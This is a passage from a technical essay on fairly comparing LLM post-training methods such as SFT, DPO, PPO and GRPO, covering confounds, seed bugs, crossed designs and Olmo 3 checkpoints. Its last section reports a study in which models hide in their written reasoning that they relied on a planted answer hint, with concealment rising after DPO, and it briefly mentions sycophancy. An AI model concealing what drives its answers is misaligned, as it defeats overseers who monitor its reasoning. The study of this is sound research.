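The length limit was a greater threat to the comparison. Any reply that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's models wrote longer replies. On the main test, the limit cut off 1–10% of GRPO's replies, depending on the run, and at most 3.3% of rejection sampling's. Chaudhry calculated a worst case for GRPO by counting every cut-off reply as correct for rejection sampling and wrong for GRPO. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

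On a harder test with longer problems, the length limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's replies, which makes those results unusable for judging either method. Chaudhry later doubled the limit for some of the models trained on curated prompts. GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one, so the seemingly neutral original limit had hidden some of the difference between the methods. Even with the doubled limit, 11–31% of GRPO's replies to the harder problems were cut off.

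GRPO mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. This fits the covariance formula, in which optimization can amplify only what the starting model already does some of the time. However, the experiment measures accuracy on one synthetic task with one 4B model. The same two methods could rank differently on flattery, where the reward comes from a learned model with its own errors.

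### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is a larger controlled comparison that covers many more methods and shows how hard it is to rank them fairly. It used a single codebase, OXRL, for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods. KTO learns from single replies marked good or bad. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a reply.

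| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The ranking reverses between 3B and 7B, with SFT going from best to worst and SimPO from worst to best. Li concludes that the ranking depends on scale and advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to deploy. The advice is sound, but other differences between the runs could have produced much of the reversal.

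One of them is the scoring rule. The 3B starting model appears to be far worse than the 1.5B one because the strict rule behind these scores accepts an answer only in a set format. A more flexible rule, which looks for the number elsewhere in the reply, gives a different picture. (The 3B figures for tuned models in this table come from Li's original runs, before the correction of a bug.)

| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
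|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO comes fourth of the five methods at 7B, behind DPO, KTO and another DPO variant called IPO. Its rise from last place to first therefore depends mostly on how it formats answers. At 3B, flexible scoring puts every tuned model in the table about 19 to 22 points below the starting model, including the SFT model that seemed to gain 7 points. Among the same five methods, which do not include GRPO, SFT still falls from first place at 1.5B to last at 7B under flexible scoring, although its deficit at 7B shrinks.

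The training data could explain that fall. SFT learned from GSM8K's reference answers, while DPO, KTO and SimPO learned from preferences between replies that the models had generated themselves, so comparing SFT with DPO changes the data along with the optimizer. The difference in data may also matter more at some model sizes than at others. The reference answers are the same for every model, but a 7B model probably writes better solutions than a 1.5B model, so the preference methods may have had better data at 7B. Running SFT on the chosen replies from the preference data would separate the effect of the data from that of the optimizer.

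All the starting models were also Qwen's Instruct versions, which the company had already post-trained. The comparison therefore shows what another round of each method adds to a finished assistant, not how the methods would differ on a base model. A small effect may mean only that earlier training had already produced most of the change the method would make.

A third change between 3B and 7B was the training method. Li trained all the weights in models up to 3B, but at 7B used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA and found almost the same scores as with full training. This makes LoRA a less likely cause, but without full training runs at 7B, Li cannot rule out that LoRA matters only in larger models.

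The differences between methods also shrank on other tests. At 1.5B, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. In this study, the optimizer therefore mostly affected performance on the task used in training, and partly affected how the answers looked.

### Seeds that did nothing and 19 chances to be lucky

Li discovered after the main runs that the seed had not been reaching the component that shuffles the training data, so it always used seed 0. As a result, runs meant to measure noise were copies of one another. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

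With the bug fixed, the three DPO runs at 1.5B scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. KTO ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%, and SimPO averaged 38.7%, nearly 5 points below its original score. At 3B, two DPO runs differed by 4 points. Li reports that the rankings at these two sizes held up, but SFT, KTO and SimPO have only one corrected result each at 3B, and there were no corrected runs at 7B. The winning 7B score therefore comes from a single run, and its 2-point lead over DPO is well within the variation between seeds at smaller sizes.

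In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with vanilla DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each method. If none of the alternatives truly differed from DPO, and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, 19 independent tests would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one. To account for these multiple comparisons, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and so required a p-value below 0.0026.

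| Method | Average score | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO and DPOP, the two best variants, would each have passed the ordinary significance threshold, so a paper that tested only one of them could have reported an improvement over DPO. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was reliably better than DPO, and only SimPO was reliably worse.

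But Li goes too far in concluding that changes to the loss function are worth about one point. The DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. By the rule of 16(s/δ)² runs per version, detecting a one-point difference would take about 80 runs of each method, even at the uncorrected threshold. Five runs can reliably detect only differences of 4 points or more, and the correction raises that figure further, so the experiment could have missed several variants that are 2 or 3 points better than DPO. The reported noise is also hard to interpret, because Li states that 12 of the 20 methods finished with identical losses for all five seeds, as the bug would produce, yet reports a nonzero spread in accuracy for every method.

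SimPO's poor result may depend on its settings. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but the number has a different meaning in each. SimPO's loss is

−log σ( β · (average log-probability per token of the chosen reply − the same average for the rejected reply) − γ ),

with a target margin γ that Li set to 0.5. A pair meets this target only when the two averages differ by 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes a typical token of the chosen reply about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. Training therefore keeps pushing on almost every pair, with no reference model to hold it back. A larger β or a smaller γ would set a more modest target, and SimPO might then have scored closer to DPO.

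### What to match, and what matching leaves open

Matching prompts is necessary but does not make the training data equal. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and GRPO models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The GRPO models learned from their own replies, while the SFT models learned from a 32B model's worked solutions, at a learning rate 50 times as high. The paper nevertheless describes the data as identical and attributes any difference between the models solely to the method. Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before training, 76.1% after GRPO and 30.1% after SFT. The drop after SFT could come from SFT itself, from imitating another model's writing, or from the learning rate. Running SFT on the model's own correct replies, at several learning rates, would help to separate these causes.

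Two methods given the same number of sampled replies can still differ widely in how many tokens they train on and how many updates they make. On Chaudhry's easy prompts, both methods had 19,200 replies available. Rejection sampling trained on 47 million tokens in about 6,900 updates, and GRPO trained on 12 million tokens in 300. Equalizing the number of updates would have made GRPO run for too long or rejection sampling stop too early. A developer should match whatever is scarce in practice, such as sampled replies, labels or computing time, and report the other quantities.

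Li gave every method a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which favors the methods that work well at that value. It is fairer to give each method equal tuning effort than equal settings, by trying the same number of configurations for each and choosing among them on problems that are not in the final test. A win by the favored method is more convincing if its rival received extra tuning, as in Chaudhry's experiment.

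To match strength, the developer runs each method at several strengths and measures how far each model has moved from the starting point, for example by its KL divergence. The developer can then plot the rate of flattery against that distance, with one curve per method. In the simple example where reward depends only on agreement, the curves for best-of-N and RLHF coincide, so any difference in flattery between two runs comes from a difference in strength. In the example with rare superb corrections, the curve for RLHF never rises above 33%, while best-of-4 reaches 67%. Measuring the distance is especially important for methods without a KL penalty, including GRPO as both Chaudhry and Li ran it, because their strength depends on the learning rate and the number of steps and can't be read from a single setting.

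The developer should use the same list of seeds for every method, evaluate all the models on the same machine, and publish each run's score. If two seeds give exactly the same score, the seed is probably not being passed to the part of the code it was supposed to change. It also helps to name the main comparison before training and to count every method tried, including failed ones, when setting the significance threshold.

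## Varying data and optimizer together

An optimizer test on one dataset might give the opposite result on another. Dataset comparisons that use one optimizer have the same weakness. Djuhera and colleagues kept DPO fixed to compare five preference datasets fairly, so their ranking strictly holds only for DPO. A crossed experiment trains a model with every combination of dataset and optimizer, so it can show whether such results hold for the other datasets and optimizers tested.

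### Five datasets and two optimizers

The 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues is old for this field but still a good example of the design. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and trained it on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. The preferences came from votes on a question-and-answer site (StackExchange), volunteers comparing chatbots (Chatbot Arena), other human annotators (HH-RLHF) and language models (Nectar and UltraFeedback). The overall score is the average of scores for six skills, measured on 11 benchmarks in total. Before this training, the model scored 56.8 overall and 91.8 on safety.

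| Preference data | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

Switching from the worst of the five datasets to the best raises the overall score by 6.3 points under either method, while switching from DPO to PPO raises it by 0.7 points on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative effect of the data, because the range of five scores is usually wider than the gap between two. But even two datasets picked at random differ by about 2.8 points, four times the average effect of the method. The datasets also rank in the same order under both methods, which is somewhat reassuring for dataset studies that use only DPO.

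PPO's average advantage of 0.7 points is less certain. Ivison and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but they trained each combination only once. In a separate test of training speed, a PPO run with the same setup as the UltraFeedback one scored 61.7 instead of 62.2. That half-point difference between supposedly identical runs is large compared with the average advantage.

A later survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), repeats the finding in a stronger form. Under the heading "Data Quality Dominates", it compares an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from choosing PPO over DPO. The 8 points are the best dataset's gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5 points are PPO's largest gain over DPO in mathematics. Data did matter more in this experiment, but the two figures don't show by how much because they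 measure different things.

### A safety gain from one dataset

PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, averaged over the five datasets. This gap comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 12.1 points higher. On the other four datasets the differences were +0.6, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.1, or about −0.2 on average. A developer who read only the five-dataset average might switch from DPO to PPO to make a model safer, but the switch would have made almost no difference on four of the datasets.

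Training on the Chatbot Arena data made the model less safe under both methods. DPO lowered the safety score by 24.5 points relative to the SFT model, and PPO lowered it by 12.4. This is probably because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic replies, as Ivison and colleagues suggest. PPO was safer than DPO here only because it absorbed less of that preference. The safety score also accounts for PPO's entire overall advantage on this dataset, since its average over the other five skills was 0.9 points below DPO's.

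Testing one factor at a time would have missed this or exaggerated it. A researcher who first chose the best dataset, UltraFeedback, and then compared the methods on it would have found a safety difference of −0.1. Starting from Chatbot Arena instead, the researcher would have found a difference of 12.1 and might have called it a property of PPO.

Reasoning and truthfulness also show this pattern. PPO's average gain in reasoning was 1.3 points, but it gained 5.4 on Nectar and an average of 0.3 on the other four datasets. Nectar was the worst of the five datasets for reasoning under DPO and the second best under PPO. In truthfulness, PPO lost 8.0 points on Nectar and gained 2.2 on UltraFeedback. Coding is the only skill in which PPO scored higher on all five datasets.

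Analysis of variance (ANOVA) can measure the size of these interactions. It splits the variation in a grid of results into a part for each factor and a remainder that the factors don't explain separately. For the overall score, the data account for 96% of the variation, the method for 3% and the remainder for 1%. For safety, the shares are 89%, 2% and 9%, so the remainder is almost five times the method's share. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), which applies ANOVA to a grid of pretraining runs, warns that with one run per combination the remainder mixes interaction with noise. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a 12-point gap, but confirming that would require repeated runs.

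A simpler explanation for the Chatbot Arena result is that PPO may have learned less of the volunteers' preferences because it stopped early. Ivison and colleagues cut the other datasets to 60,908 examples, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. Their PPO recipe goes through the prompts once, 64 at a time, which gives about 950 updates on the larger datasets and 320 on Chatbot Arena. They mention elsewhere that PPO needed about 900 updates to converge. DPO went through the pairs three times. If this explanation is right, the interaction reflects optimization strength more than anything specific to PPO. Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the SFT model would help decide between the explanations.

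### What "the same data" leaves different

Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO "exactly the same data" only in the sense of the same labeled pairs and prompts.

On UltraFeedback, DPO trains the assistant on about 122,000 replies that other models wrote, while PPO trains it on about 61,000 of its own replies, one per prompt. Switching from DPO to PPO therefore changes the loss, adds a reward model, and replaces other models' replies with the assistant's own.

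Two recent studies suggest that the last of these changes can have a large effect by itself. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly by running SFT on its own correct, short answers. When the researchers sampled new answers from the current model throughout training, replies became much shorter without a loss of accuracy. When they collected each batch of answers well in advance, still using SFT and the same filter, replies became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

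*CroCo* (2026) made a similar comparison with DPO. Training EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs built from its own replies improved it in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs built from the replies of aya, a 3B model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the replies matters here and their quality does not. But the 3B model's replies may also be worse, so this swap can't separate the effect of source from that of quality.

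A third training condition would make a DPO–PPO comparison more informative. The developer samples several replies to each prompt from the assistant, uses the PPO reward model to pick a better and a worse one, and runs DPO on those pairs, replacing them with new ones during training. If the resulting model behaves like the PPO model, the fresh replies and the reward model explain most of the difference between PPO and ordinary DPO. If it behaves like the ordinary DPO model, the loss function is the more likely cause.

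### Measuring how training changes a model's stance

The benchmarks in Ivison and colleagues' grid mostly measure ability. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025, revised 2026) applies a crossed design to something closer to character, the side a model takes on contested questions such as whether to stop immigration.

The test has 50 questions on each of 11 topics. A model answers every question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities gives three numbers per topic that add up to one. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

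The study then defines two measures of change during a training phase:

- Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of the phase minus its probability at the start. If support for immigration goes from 0.40 to 0.55, the drift magnitude for support is +0.15.
- Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual high or low point. A drift time of 0.1 means that the change was essentially complete after a tenth of the training.

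Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, using either WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT) or Alpaca (machine-written instructions and answers). On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 0.38, while Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. On abortion, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.73. These shifts fit the datasets' content, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as its content.

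Most of these changes had a drift time of 0.09. Nearly all the reported SFT times are multiples of 0.09, so this appears to be the first saved checkpoint, and the changes may have happened earlier.

### Is the effect of standard preference data minimal?

From these SFT models, Bhatia and colleagues ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift". The published changes in the probability of support after training on UltraFeedback are:

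| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the abortion row, at least next to the 0.73 from SFT, but not the climate action row, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and lowered neutrality by 0.24. If these figures describe the WildChat-trained Llama 3 3B, as the surrounding text implies, SFT had raised neutrality on climate by 0.25, and SimPO then reversed almost all of that increase.

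The three methods also produced different results. On climate action, DPO left support almost unchanged and moved 0.10 from neutral to opposed, while PPO and SimPO moved the model toward support. With 50 questions per topic and no repeated training runs, differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.27 is less likely to be. The choice of optimizer seems to have mattered even with ordinary preference data.

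Still, most of the changes were smaller than those from SFT, and Bhatia and colleagues have a good explanation. They estimated the stance of both replies in each preference pair and found that the difference, which they call the value gap, was usually almost zero. When the gap is that small, the labels depend on things like tone and length and contain little information about which side to take. Similarly, Geng and colleagues found that training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed how many headings a model wrote.

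### Widening the gap

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large value gap. They had a 72B Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics. They labeled the supportive reply as preferred in one version of the dataset and reversed the labels in the other. The design is strong because the two versions contain exactly the same text.

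The table shows how far Llama 3 3B moved toward the preferred stance, averaged over the 11 topics from the published results.

| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| WildChat | oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca | support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Preference optimization can clearly change a model's stance when the preference data has a wide value gap, so its small effects in the earlier test were partly due to that test's data. The size of the change depends heavily on the method. On the WildChat-trained model, DPO moved the answers nearly halfway across the scale, while PPO hardly moved them.

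Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the values learned during SFT, and they attribute this to its KL penalty. The last row of the table shows that this doesn't always hold. When the same model had gone through SFT on Alpaca and the labels favored opposition, PPO moved it by 0.36, more than DPO did. The recipe used the same KL penalty throughout, so the penalty alone can't explain why PPO moved one model and not the other.

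The covariance formula suggests a possible reason. PPO can only reinforce opposing replies that the model writes during training. The WildChat-trained model often declines to take a side, so it may have produced too few opposing replies for the reward to have much effect. The Alpaca-trained model gives opinions more freely. DPO doesn't depend on the model writing opposing replies, because the dataset supplies them. Counting the stances in the replies sampled during PPO would test this explanation.

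The published tables list identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama 3 3B and the Alpaca-trained Qwen 3 4B, so at least one set must be wrong. The finding about PPO still holds if the numbers are right for either model, because PPO moved the WildChat-trained versions of both models by 0.05 or less when the labels favored opposition.

The other problem is that DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. This could explain why DPO moved the WildChat-trained model so much further, and it makes the overall ranking of the three methods unreliable. It explains the reversal between the two SFT datasets less convincingly, because each method's learning rate was the same for both datasets.

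### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Some interactions between data and optimizer are easier to predict. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate misaligned teacher models, using SFT or a method labeled OPD. Each teacher had been trained on one of four kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after three passes through the data.

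| Teacher's task | SFT | OPD | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 15.0 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 1.27 |
| Critique | 31.5 | 40.9 | 9.4 | 1.30 |
| Advice | 40.3 | 49.9 | 9.6 | 1.24 |
| Tutor | 47.3 | 59.0 | 11.7 | 1.25 |

OPD produced about a quarter more misaligned answers than SFT on every task, although the gap in percentage points is almost three times as large on tutoring as on summarization. A developer could use the stable ratio between the methods to guess OPD's result on a fifth task from an SFT run alone. The comparison is also fairer than most, because the researchers searched over learning rates and reported the best runs.

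No such rule would have predicted the results for Chatbot Arena or the Alpaca-trained model, where the method's effect nearly vanished or changed direction on other data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) found another irregular case when it combined methods for cleaning preference data with DPO and seven other preference methods. The leading cleaning methods helped in most settings, but some optimizers worked especially well with a particular cleaning method. A team that picks its cleaning method using DPO and then changes optimizer should therefore retest that choice.

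### Planning a crossed experiment on a small budget

The smallest useful design has two datasets and two optimizers, which makes four cells (combinations to train). All four are needed because, with only three, the developer would have to predict the fourth by assuming that the effects of the dataset and the optimizer add together, and the experiment should test that assumption.

Skipping cells saves more time in larger grids, because some cells can take much longer to run than others. In Ivison and colleagues' study, a DPO run on UltraFeedback took 9 hours, while PPO took 3 days plus about 10 hours for the reward model. At those rates, the full grid of five datasets and two methods would take about 455 hours, including 410 for the five PPO runs. Running both methods on only Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF would take about 182 hours and still show the safety interaction.

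The developer could find such a pair by running the method that needs less compute on every dataset, then running the other method on the datasets that moved the behavior most and least. The developer should select datasets by their effect on the behavior in question, since the two datasets with the best overall scores, UltraFeedback and Nectar, show no safety interaction. The chosen datasets also need fresh runs of the first method with new seeds, because an extreme result from a single run is partly luck.

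Screening with one method can miss effects that another would produce. DPO moved support for climate action by 0.01 and SimPO moved it by 0.27, so a developer who screened with DPO would have dropped that combination and missed the larger shift. Running the expensive method on one dataset that looked uninteresting in screening partly guards against this.

Dropping middle settings is safer than dropping combinations of extreme settings. Three datasets of intermediate quality, or three intermediate values of β, mostly fill in the curve between the extremes, and the developer can use those runs for repeats instead. For two factors with two settings each, an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of δ points takes about 32(s/δ)² runs per cell, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For an interaction of 12 points, that is about one run per cell if s is 2 and six if s is 5. The developer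 needs to know s first, and can get a rough estimate by repeating one cell several times.

With four or more factors, such as data, optimizer, starting model and optimization strength, testing a balanced half of the cells can be enough. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent using 8 of the 16 cells. This design separates main effects from two-factor interactions, but it cannot separate each two-factor interaction from one other. For the four training factors above, the interaction between data and optimizer would be inseparable from the one between starting model and strength. More cells are needed if both interactions are suspected.

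*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* shows how repeating runs helps in such a design, although it concerns pretraining. With one seed, the researchers had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, and their estimate was about six times too high. Only three of the five ingredients stood out. With a second seed, a fourth ingredient and several interactions became clear. The fifth ingredient, an extra gate in the network, had helped when added alone to the baseline but made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations.

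The model with all five ingredients was the best of the 16, but the researchers couldn't tell whether removing the gate would improve it, because that combination wasn't in the half they had chosen to train. The researchers in the coding-agent study filled a similar gap by adding the combination they predicted would be best based on the main effects. A company should likewise reserve enough budget to train the version it intends to release, with more than one seed, and compare the result with the prediction from the rest of the grid.

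## Reading a released pipeline stage by stage

Even the smallest crossed experiment needs four trained models. A developer who cannot afford to train them can sometimes download checkpoints that another team saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, then show the café plan to all three and count the flattering replies. Blank and colleagues did much the same with Olmo 3 and found that sycophantic agreement jumped at DPO and persisted through reinforcement learning. The results are harder to interpret than those of a crossed experiment, because the team that built the pipeline wanted a good model and had no reason to vary the possible causes separately.

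### Three lineages from one base model

One of Olmo 3's three branches, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues trained the other two, Think and Instruct, with the same three methods in the same order. A difference between these two still doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because only Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and the 7B versions differ in other ways too.

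| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starts from | base model | Think after SFT |
| SFT examples | 2.27 million, mostly with written reasoning | 2.15 million, without it |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | 260,000, including longer conversations |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 105,000 | 172,000, with easier mathematics and code |
| Longest reply allowed in reinforcement learning | 32,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |

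### A stage is more than an optimizer

If a behavior changes more at Think's DPO stage than at its SFT stage, the reason may be the optimizer, the data or the starting weights, because all three differ between the stages.

A stage also includes the developers' choices. Think's published SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. For Instruct, the team ran reinforcement learning starting from two DPO candidates and picked the final model by benchmark scores, reply length and informal trial questions. A habit can therefore appear at a stage because the team picked a candidate that had it.

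Ettinger and colleagues trained a few extra models that separate some of these causes. In one test, they ran reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand. The table gives scores on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems.

| Earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.1 | 83.2 | −0.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 83.7 | 86.8 | +3.1 |

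The released pipeline follows only the second row. Someone with just those checkpoints would credit reinforcement learning with three points that it did not add without DPO. Each combination had only one training run, so the size of this interaction is uncertain. The interaction nearly disappears in the average over ten benchmarks, where reinforcement learning added 1.8 points after SFT alone and 1.4 after DPO.

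Another extra run separated the effect of DPO from that of its data. Starting from a development version of the SFT model, the team ran more SFT on the chosen replies from the preference pairs, and the benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the full pairs, from the same starting weights, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. Both runs used the same chosen replies, so the gain depended on the contrast with the rejected ones.

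*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* includes this kind of check in its design. Its five paths include SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in both orders, so each method is applied both directly after SFT and after the other method. The earlier stages normally use balanced data, so the last stage usually starts from a model with no strong leaning.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Someone who asks a post-trained model for the same story 16 times tends to get close variations on two or three stories. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced this loss through 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model, three each from Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They used 15 tasks, from school mathematics to fiction, and sampled 16 replies to every prompt. A separate network turned each final answer, without its reasoning, into a vector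 e that represents its meaning. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of replies).

A score of 0 means that the network detects no difference in meaning between the replies. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

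| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from having fewer wrong answers. Among correct replies alone, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, a test of following format instructions.

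Karouzos and colleagues connect Think's steep early loss of diversity with its SFT replies, which came from only two teacher models. Instruct's SFT replies came from a wider range of sources, and Instruct lost more of its diversity at DPO. The researchers suggest that DPO reduced Think's diversity only slightly because little remained after SFT.

Another possible explanation for the lost diversity is that Think writes out its reasoning, which may steer all 16 samples toward one answer. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so the Think models answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but diversity stayed about the same on most tasks at all three stages. The largest exceptions were fiction and IFEval, where suppressing the reasoning recovered about 15% of the lost diversity. The visible reasoning therefore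 explains little of the loss.

Like a persona test, this test changes only the input and holds the weights fixed, so its results indicate that most of the cause is in the weights. According to the paper's abstract, training data put it there, but the test can't show that because the weights also reflect the objective and the starting checkpoint.

### The loss that contains a recovery

It is easy to read Instruct's −38 as the damage done by Instruct's SFT data, and to conclude that these data were gentler than Think's. But Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points. In the order in which training happened, the figures are:

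| Checkpoint | Diversity left |
|---|---|
| Base model | 100% |
| Think after SFT | 38% |
| Instruct after SFT | 62% |
| Instruct after DPO | 39% |
| Instruct after reinforcement learning | 34% |

Instruct's SFT stage raised diversity by 24 points after the previous SFT stage had lowered it, so these checkpoints don't support a general rule that SFT reduces diversity. They also don't show how Instruct's data would have affected the base model. The recovery may come from the broader data, as Karouzos and colleagues think likely, or from retraining a narrowed model on almost any different data.

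The two lineages had different data and lost diversity at different stages, but their starting weights also differed and nobody varied the data alone. This is why they write that the loss of diversity "co-varies" with data composition. Other parts of the paper are less careful. For example, the abstract ends by calling the loss "determined during training by data composition", which is a causal claim.

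The explanation for reinforcement learning has a similar gap. Diversity rose by 4 points in Think and fell by 5 in Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues list different prompts for the two lineages and a reply length limit four times as high for Think. But Karouzos and colleagues describe the two stages as the same and conclude that the models' states before the stage probably made the difference.

Each finding would need its own extra run.

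| Finding | Run that would test the cause |
|---|---|
| Think loses more than Instruct at SFT | Train the base model directly on Instruct's SFT data |
| Instruct loses more than Think at DPO | Run DPO on each SFT checkpoint with the other lineage's pairs |
| Reinforcement learning affects the two in opposite directions | Start from both DPO checkpoints with the same prompts and length limit |
| RL-Zero keeps 93% | Train the base model by SFT, stopping when it has moved as far as RL-Zero |

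The first of these is clearly feasible. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, trained the 7B base model on Instruct's SFT data for a different purpose. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an intermediate Instruct model without Think's SFT, which averaged 44.5 on their benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for the version with it. Someone would only have to measure the diversity of such a model, though this would show the effect of the whole dataset. To test whether two teachers are too few, a developer would keep the prompts the same and vary only the number of teachers.

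The last run in the table is needed because the RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity by changing very little. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The reward also affected diversity somewhat. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

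Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, used the Think lineage of Olmo 3 32B to find out when a model begins to conceal what influenced its answer. They chose 100 multiple-choice questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, and planted a wrong answer in a block of metadata in each prompt. They sampled 20 replies per question and had a judge model decide whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the planted answer.

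| Checkpoint | Replies that followed the hint | Share of those that concealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 78% |
| After SFT | 19% | 43% |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 51% |

Among the post-trained checkpoints, concealment rises at the DPO stage, and the later change is not statistically significant. After SFT, the model often works out the right answer, notes that the metadata give a different one, and openly switches to it. After DPO, the model more often reworks its derivation until it reaches the planted answer.

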